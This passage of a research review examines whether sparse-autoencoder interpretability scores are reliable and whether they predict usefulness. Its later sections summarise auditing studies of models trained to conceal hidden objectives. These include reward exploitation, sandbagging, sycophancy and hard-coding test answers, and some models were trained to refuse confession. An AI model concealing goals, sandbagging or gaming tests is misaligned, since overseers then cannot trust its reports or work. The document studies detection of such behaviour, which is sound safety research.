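Reconstruction error is precise for reasons that have little to do with interpretability. Calculating it doesn't require choosing latents at random or having a language model judge them, and training minimises it directly. Two of the four SAEs also had twice as many active latents as the others, which makes reconstruction easier whether or not the latents are interpretable.

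The Matryoshka versions show that two metrics can each give repeatable results without establishing which version has the better latents. The versions differ in how many smaller groups of latents must also reconstruct the activations at each training step. Each added group makes the full reconstruction slightly worse, so reconstruction error was lowest for the version with one group from all three starting points. Probing with five latents gave the best score to the version with two groups, also from all three.

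Auto-interpretation scores are also repeatable, but they depend only on when latents are active. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder so that each latent added another latent's direction, the auto-interpretation score stayed at 0.79, while the causal editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

For a direct test of validity, Chanin used synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features, and trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each. The comparison was with how closely the latents' directions matched the true ones:

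| Test on synthetic data | Spearman correlation with the match to true features |
|---|---|
| Probing, 16 latents | 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the task |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 |

SCR looks acceptable at its usual setting, but 11 of the 35 SAEs scored higher on it than an artificial SAE that contained the true features exactly. On variants of the synthetic data, its correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though each variant had only five trained SAEs. Probing did better, but on the simplest tasks nearly every SAE was over 99% accurate, so it is hard to tell good ones apart. Auto-interpretation could not be tested because synthetic features have no text for an explainer to describe.

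### Steady averages and unsteady latents

The two studies are compatible because averaging reduces noise. If the errors are independent, averaging over 1,000 latents divides their standard deviation by about 32. Chanin also repeated the auto-interpretation test on the same 1,000 latents for each of four SAEs, and the average score had a standard deviation of 0.002 to 0.003 between runs. Under the same assumption, a single latent's score would have had a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.09. So an SAE's average could be reliable to the second decimal place even while its ten highest-scoring latents changed from run to run.

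The detection results of van der Ben and colleagues fit this account. On Pythia, the average stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 over the five draws, while the ICC was 0.18. Each score appears to rest on about 20 texts, so one changed answer moves it by 0.05, about as much as latents typically differed from one another. The account doesn't explain the simulation results, where all the scores in a draw shifted up or down together. Adding more latents would not remove that error.

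Scores for single latents can be stable under better conditions. Chen kept each explanation fixed and had one scorer, Jev, judge every token. Simulation scores from two halves of the texts then had a reliability of 0.89 to 0.93. That was enough to rank latents, but not to choose between explanations of the same latent. With ten texts per latent, the highest-scoring explanation differed between the two halves for 25% to 31% of latents.

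The scoring model adds some noise. When *C²R* replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the scorer, the new auto-interpretation scores correlated with the old ones at above 0.81 for every SAE method, so rankings mostly stayed the same. A model's ratings of the same answer can also vary. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two language models rated the same answers to questions 50 times, and 45% of the variation in their ratings came from the repetition. That task leaves more room for opinion than deciding whether a text fits an explanation.

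### The puzzle of fuzzing

Fuzzing had the highest correlation with human ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues, at 0.69, but was the least reliable score here. The two versions of the test can't have been equally reliable, because noise limits how well a score can correlate with anything else. A correlation of 0.69 requires a reliability of at least 0.69², or 0.48, whereas the ICC of about 0.25 under rewording would allow a correlation of at most √0.25, or 0.5.

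In the rewording experiment on Pythia, fuzzing scores were spread out almost as widely as detection scores, and detection had an ICC of 0.82. This makes it less likely that the difference arose because the latents in the later study were too similar for fuzzing to separate. The small number of texts doesn't explain the difference either, because detection used about as many.

More likely, the scorer was close to guessing. Average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, while Paulo and colleagues reported a median of 0.70 even with a small scorer. If a model can't tell good marks from bad ones, incidental differences in phrasing will affect its answers. It is unclear why Gemini Flash did so badly, though it had instructions to reject a text if even one marked token was wrong. The instability is therefore stronger evidence against this version of fuzzing than against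 the method in general. Paulo and colleagues used only one explanation per latent, so their study could not have detected sensitivity to wording.

### What researchers should report

van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check before anyone treats a difference in scores as a difference between SAEs. The researcher repeats the evaluation with several random draws, then calculates the ICC and the top-k lift. An ICC below 0.5 or a lift below 2 is a warning. Detection, the most stable score in their own study, fails on the ICC for both models. The check is affordable, since five draws on Pythia took about 6,000 calls to a language model.

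They also ask papers to state the corpus, the number of examples and how the researchers chose them, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability.

Averaging over draws would make scores for single latents more reliable. If one draw has reliability r and the errors are independent, the average of n draws has reliability nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). For detection on Pythia, averaging five draws would raise reliability from 0.18 to 0.52. On Apertus, reaching 0.5 would take about 13 draws. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), a study of how consistently language models classify people's states, warns that the reliability of an average overstates that of a single run, so a paper should report the reliability of whichever it uses.

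Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP, and reporting the reconstruction metrics together with probing, causal editing and auto-interpretation. Running each SAE with several seeds would also help. By Chanin's formula, three runs per SAE would lower the smallest detectable difference in auto-interpretation from 0.016 to about 0.009. The larger probing test was the most reliable of the six, which Chanin attributes to its more careful method of fitting classifiers and its use of 113 datasets, up from five in the older version. Other tests could copy both, and could replace random samples of latents with a rule that selects them the same way for every SAE.

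## Whether high scores predict usefulness for finding model behaviours

People often interpret a model to find behaviour that nobody has noticed, such as a slant towards one country in its policy advice. If a tool helps someone learn something true about a model that they did not know, it is interpretable enough for that purpose, even if human raters or automated scorers give its explanations low scores.

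Researchers who judge explanations by their usefulness don't have to agree on what counts as understanding or have a list of the model's true features. The standard is also hard to meet by accident, because an explanation that sounds good doesn't count unless it helps someone find a behaviour. To test this, a researcher can train a hidden behaviour into a model, give the model to someone who doesn't know what the behaviour is, and count how often that person finds it.

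However, such tests require a lot of resources, and their results depend on the task and the user's skill. Success at a task also doesn't show that the units match the model's own features. In the tests by Korznikov and colleagues, an SAE with a largely random decoder edited facts as well as a trained one. Whether the units match the model's features matters for predicting how the model will act in new situations, but not for someone who only wants the edit.

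### Measuring what an explanation adds

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, define two measures of usefulness:

$$\text{Explanation utility} = P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

$$\text{Debugging utility} = P(\text{error fixed} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{error fixed} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

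Suppose people predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request. They are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 82% of the time with one, so explanation utility is 0.12. If engineers fix 12 of 40 faults without explanations and 18 of 40 similar faults with them, debugging utility is 0.45 − 0.30, or 0.15. Both measures can be negative. An explanation that lowered accuracy to 64% would have a utility of −0.06.

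Unlike these measures, an auto-interpretation score includes no comparison with people who lack the explanation, and it concerns a unit's activity rather than the model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues, for example, found no evidence that GPT-2 XL neurons with high-scoring explanations affected the model's answers in the way those explanations implied.

### Task results in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built *SAEBench* because they doubted that better reconstruction meant more useful SAEs. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Two of the benchmark's eight tests are the proxy metrics, loss recovered and auto-interpretation. The others are probing, feature absorption, causal editing, spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and unlearning. In the unlearning test, they set latents linked to dangerous biology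 to negative values, then check whether the model has lost that knowledge but kept the rest.

The proxy metrics sometimes agreed with the task results and sometimes did not:

| Comparison | Proxy metrics | Task results |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU against other designs | Worst reconstruction | Worst on absorption, causal editing, SCR and TPP, but similar on unlearning |
| Matryoshka against TopK and BatchTopK | Worse reconstruction | Better on absorption, causal editing, probing, SCR and TPP |
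| P-annealing (a variant of ReLU) against Gated | Worse reconstruction | Less absorption |
| More latents against fewer | Better reconstruction and auto-interpretation | More absorption, and lower SCR for most designs |

A researcher relying on reconstruction scores would therefore have identified a generally weak design but rejected Matryoshka, which did best on most tasks. Matryoshka's lead holds for roughly 40 to 200 active latents per token and often disappeared above that. Chanin found SCR and TPP unreliable, so the results on absorption, probing and causal editing deserve more weight.

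The last row poses the biggest problem for auto-interpretation. As dictionaries grew, single latents became easier to predict from their explanations, but a general concept was more likely to be scattered across many latents. Scoring latents one at a time can't reveal this scattering. Sparsity creates a similar conflict, since fewer active latents often helped interpretability, while more active latents helped causal editing and TPP. Zhang and Wang argue that small SAEs in particular have to sacrifice reconstruction to get readable latents, and that this limits their scores on causal editing and TPP.

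All of these tasks start from a concept the researcher has already chosen and labelled. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that such tests cover only a small part of what a language model represents. The tests show whether an SAE has a clean latent for gender or for the first letter of a word, but not whether it would help anyone find a behaviour they had not thought of.

### Interpretability and steering

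Steering adds a latent's direction to the model's activations as it generates text, to push the text towards the concept in the latent's explanation. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a proxy metric predicts how well steering works. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE they averaged the auto-interpretation scores of 1,000 latents, then steered with 100 of them.

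A language model rated each steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{Steering score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any one rating makes the whole score zero. A latent therefore can't score well by making the model repeat one word.

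Over all 90 SAEs, Kendall's τ between the two scores was 0.30. In other words, the SAE with the better auto-interpretation score was also the better one for steering in about 65% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The relation depended on sparsity:

| Active latents per token | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
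| 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Each row has only 15 SAEs, and only the first result is statistically significant. Still, the values are positive across the range of 20 to 200 active latents in which researchers usually work. Auto-interpretation looks like a fair guide to steering for very sparse SAEs and a weak one for denser ones. Each row also mixes three language models, so some of the agreement may come from differences between the models. Within a single model, τ ranged from 0.22 to 0.46.

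Wang and colleagues then chose latents by how much amplifying each one changed the spread of probability over the most likely next tokens. Steering with the latents that caused the largest changes raised the steering score by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. Among these latents, steering scores no longer correlated with auto-interpretation scores (τ was about 0).

In outlining their procedure, the researchers describe the second result as a comparison between interpretability and the gain from selection. An SAE that already steered well has less to gain, so a τ of 0 would not prove that interpretability is irrelevant to steering. Still, selecting latents by a direct measure of their effect on output produced better latents for changing output. As with the *SAEBench* tasks, though, the researcher names the concept first.

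### Comparisons with simpler methods

A tool also has to beat whatever people would use without it. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reviews two large comparisons from the same year in which SAEs did not outperform the alternatives.

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained one classifier on the activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B and another on the latents of one of its SAEs. The SAE classifier did no better, even when the training examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled.

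In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues compared an SAE with other methods on 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including asking a language model whether the concept was present, beat the SAE at detecting concepts in text. For steering, prompting the model to include the concept and fine-tuning it on suitable examples both beat the SAE. After results like these, Smith and colleagues, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, announced that they would give SAE research a lower priority.

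Peng and colleagues offer two explanations. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a classifier that uses latents starts at a disadvantage. And companies train language models to follow instructions, so asking a model for a concept usually works.

Karvonen and colleagues also report that simpler methods beat SAEs on several *SAEBench* tasks. A method that learned its edits from labelled examples scored 0.87 on causal editing, while the trained SAEs in the Korznikov and Chanin studies scored about 0.7. SAEs did beat one weak alternative, probing with single dimensions of the model's activations.

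These comparisons help in deciding whether to use an SAE at all for a given task, but they don't show whether an SAE with better proxy scores would have closed the gap.

### Concepts that nobody specified in advance

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results all come from tasks in which the researcher supplies the concept, such as detection, steering and unlearning. In other tasks the researcher has to find the concept, such as what makes people click on a headline. Prompting is little help when nobody knows what to prompt for, but an SAE provides thousands of candidate concepts that a researcher can check against click data.

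Here, a familiar concept such as surprise can count as "unknown" because a researcher may not know beforehand that it predicts clicks. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier work in which a latent explained as "mentions being surprised or shocked" predicted more engagement with news, and one about food safety predicted lower restaurant ratings. The five researchers who wrote the position paper also wrote a 2025 paper on generating hypotheses with SAEs, so they are defending a use they helped develop.

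The latent's activity predicts clicks, but the researcher gets the hypothesis from the latent's explanation. If the explanation is "surprise" but fits only half of the headlines that activate the latent, the hypothesis may be wrong even though the latent's correlation with clicks is real. A detection score would reveal that error, but it would not show which accurately explained latents are worth knowing about, because a latent for commas can score as well as a latent for surprise.

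*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tries to automate the search for relevant latents. A user names a topic, and an AI agent collects prompts about it and other prompts for comparison. The agent looks for latents that are more active on the topic, and a language model screens the candidates, keeping 0.2% to 4%. The user still has to supply the concept, as in a safety example where the user asked for latents related to explosives.

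A second agent rewrites explanations and ranks the rewrites against the original by seven automatic measures, including detection, fuzzing and surprisal. A rewrite came first for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini as the writer, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando present this as an improvement, but the agent made up to four rewrites per latent. If four rewrites and the original were all equally good, a rewrite would come first 80% of the time. The agent also used the same measures to guide the rewriting and to rank the results, so the win rates are not evidence that the new explanations are more useful.

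### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

An auditing game tests discovery more directly. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another group tries to find it. In a 2025 game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in its reward and to conceal that objective. Three of four teams found it. Such audits can therefore succeed, but the number of successful teams doesn't show whether latents with higher scores were the ones that helped.

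*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an auditing game about models that deliberately do badly on tests. The auditors did not try SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too long, so the game gives no success rate for SAEs to compare with a proxy score. The researchers later examined the most active latents in two of the models and found some with explanations about programming errors, hedging and refusal. The auditors might have taken these as signs of sandbagging, but without access to the original models they could not have checked whether such latents were unusual. The researchers remain divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

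People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor so that they could repeat the test. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, loyalty to Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation, and for each one trained four versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to show it. Two versions learned from example conversations and two from invented documents describing the behaviour. The researchers also trained the two models in each pair not to confess, using a different method for each.

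The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and an audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each of the 56 models with each tool, or 896 per tool:

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
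| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many questions with the start of the answer already written | 51.6% |
| Results from another automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Each of the three best tools used a second language model to write varied prompts, then ran them in bulk on the audited model without examining its internals. When the auditor had to write such prompts itself, it did about as well as with no extra tool.

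The distinction between known and unknown concepts does not explain this result, because the auditor did not know what it was looking for. One difference is that the headline studies could check thousands of latents against clicks or ratings, which an auditor does not have. The SAE was also made for the original Llama, so it may have lacked latents for whatever the extra training added.

### Evidence that did not lead to a finding

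For the SAE tool in *AuditBench*, the researchers ran each model on 50 general questions and recorded the 50 most active latents on each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed latents about grammar or formatting, then rated how well the remaining latents on each token fitted a common theme. The researchers discarded tokens that scored below 0.4.

The SAE sometimes helped the auditor a great deal. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the auditor succeeded in one of 16 audits without extra tools and in eight of 16 with the SAE. It asked about AI policy because it saw latents about AI governance and criticism of government. But the auditor did better on the same model with each of three other tools, succeeding 14 or 15 times.

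In another case, the model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. The SAE tool returned a latent for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which was close to the hidden behaviour, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. The latent's explanation could have been perfectly accurate, so a better auto-interpretation score would not have helped.

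Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. To save time while designing tools, they used quicker tests, such as whether at least a tenth of a tool's outputs contained strong evidence of the behaviour. Tools that did well on these tests did not always help the auditor, even though such tests are much closer to real use than auto-interpretation scores are. The researchers think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

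The study's closest comparison between a proxy metric and a useful result involves the theme rating. On 12 models, the researchers tried cutoffs from 0 to 1 and counted how often the remaining outputs contained strong evidence. A cutoff of 0.4 worked best, because lower ones let in noise and higher ones removed too much. A rough filter for coherence therefore helped, but keeping only the most coherent output would have discarded evidence. This analysis compares the rating with the presence of evidence, not with successful audits.

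Every SAE audit in this study used the same SAE with the same explanations, so the study could not test whether reconstruction or auto-interpretation scores predict success. Audits using a higher-scoring SAE may or may not have found more.

### Whether latents helped people

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested usefulness on people. They trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances. To find out how its behaviour changed during training, they ran records of 900 games through a different model, from Google's Gemma family, and looked for latents whose activity rose or fell over time. These latents represent the text the player wrote rather than the player's internal activity.

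The researchers drew hypotheses from three sources: single latents, groups of latents with similar explanations, and a language model that summarised the games. One hypothesis was that the player increasingly spoke like Napoleon. Three experts judged whether each of 54 hypotheses was helpful and whether they could easily apply it to new examples. In a separate test, language models picked which of two short extracts came from earlier in training, with and without a hypothesis.

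| Source of hypotheses | Experts: helpful | Experts: easy to apply | Share that improved the models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 21% |
| Groups of latents | 0.85 | 0.83 | 90% |
| Single latents | 0.63 | 0.72 | 45% |

The experts liked the summaries best, but few of the summaries helped with the task, partly because they describe strategy over a whole game, which a 250-token extract can't show. The results in the last column are also less certain than they look, because the p-values the researchers report for individual summaries and single latents are all above their 0.05 threshold.

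Yan and colleagues then gave the task to 32 volunteers, who made 277 responses on 18 hypotheses. Most of the hypotheses from latents improved people's accuracy, while only one from the summaries did. Some made people worse:

| Hypothesis | Change for language models | Change for people |
|---|---|---|
| The player divides the map into spheres of influence | +42 points | +52 points |
| The player adopts an imperial persona | +47 points | +35 points |
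| The player switches to foreign languages | +34 points | −28 points |

These figures are rough because there were only about 15 responses per hypothesis. The way the researchers chose the extracts also made the task easier. When a hypothesis said that a behaviour increased, they picked a late extract in which the latent was active. Someone told to look for Napoleon would then have picked the right extract even if the player mentioned Napoleon equally often throughout training. In the test with language models, choosing both extracts at random lowered the average gain from latents only slightly, from 8 to 7 points, but the researchers did not run that check with people.

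Several pairs of extracts for the foreign-language hypothesis contained no foreign language. If the researchers picked those extracts because a latent was active, the latent's explanation did not fit them. A detection score can reveal that kind of fault, so proxy metrics might have screened out some of the harmful hypotheses.

The study's automatic scores matched the experts' opinions on helpfulness for 95% of groups and 75% of single latents. Always answering "helpful" would have matched about 85% and 63% of the individual ratings, so the scores added some information. But the comparison only tested agreement with the experts' opinions, and their favourite hypotheses were the least useful, so it can't establish that higher-scoring latents helped people more.

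The researchers also added ten hypotheses from groups of latents to an untrained player's instructions. The player averaged 43.7 over ten games with the hypotheses and 38.2 over ten games without them. They report a p-value of 0.006, but their test statistic is consistent with 20 games per condition, not ten. With ten, the p-value would be between about 0.05 and 0.07, so the gain is promising but not established.

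### Planted and natural behaviours

Planting a behaviour gives an audit a known right answer, but it may also make the audit too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activity, whereas a behaviour that arises in ordinary training may be spread more widely. Even among planted behaviours, their results varied with the method of planting. On models trained on documents, tools that look inside the model raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the training against confession was weaker, but lowered it by 3.5 points when that training was stronger.

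If natural behaviours are harder to find than planted ones, success rates on planted behaviours overestimate how often tools would find natural ones. The ranking of tools could change too. A tool that reads a model's internal activity might lose its advantage over other tools if a behaviour leaves only diffuse traces in that activity, or gain an advantage if the behaviour is too rare to appear in a few hundred conversations.

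*AuditBench* included one unplanned behaviour, in which some models continued past the end of an answer and invented the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered this by having a language model read 11,060 audit transcripts, of which it flagged 20.3%. They traced the fault to an error in the training data, corrected it and repeated their experiments. Reading the output was enough to find this fault, though it was frequent and visible.

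Latents helped Yan and colleagues find an unplanned behaviour. Their player earned a small reward for each message, and one latent showed that the player had begun to send duplicates. While following this up by hand, they noticed that it also wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. They confirmed both habits by searching the text. They also used latents to compare a successful training run with a failed one. From the sixth training step, three steps before the rewards diverged, a classifier using 20 latents could tell the runs apart. Most of the difference came from one latent, which tracked whether the player correctly used the command to end a phase of the game.

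In these cases the researchers used the latent to decide where to look, and could then confirm the finding with a plain text search or a count of commands. The explanation only had to be good enough to prompt that check. The researchers do not report whether these latents had unusually high auto-interpretation scores, so the cases show that latents can lead to discoveries, but not that a score would have identified which latents would do so.

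No study described here varied the proxy scores of SAEs and measured how many unknown behaviours each SAE helped someone find. A researcher could do this with the *AuditBench* models by training several SAEs on the same layer, with low, middling and high auto-interpretation scores, and giving each to the same auditor. With 896 audits per SAE and success rates near 36%, a difference of about 4.5 percentage points would be statistically significant if the audits were independent. The true threshold would be somewhat higher because repeated audits of the same model are not fully independent.
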